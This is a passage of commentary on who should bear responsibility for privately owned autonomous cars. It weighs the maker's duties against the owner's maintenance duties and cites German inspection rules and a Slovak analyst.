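A maker may reasonably object that it can't take responsibility for a car it doesn't maintain. Waymo can inspect its vehicles at a depot, but a private owner may ignore a worn tyre, leave mud on a camera or postpone an update. Germany's implementing rules require a check before each day's operation and a full inspection every 90 days, which is a lot to ask of a private owner.

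The car could do some of that work by checking its tyres, brakes and sensors before it leaves, and staying parked if anything is wrong. The maker could require regular inspections as a condition of unattended driving. The maker could also forbid modifications, though owners might fairly object that this limits their control over their own car.

Jozef Drahovský, a Slovak transport analyst whom Refresher cites, says that responsibility always remains with a human because artificial intelligence has no legal personality. That doesn't settle which person or company is responsible. A sensible division would make the maker responsible for how the car drives and the owner responsible for maintenance and misuse. A commuter asleep in the back should not be responsible for the car's decision at a dark junction, even if the car learned the junction from that commuter's trips. If no company will accept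 responsibility for that decision, the car should not be allowed to drive the route unattended.
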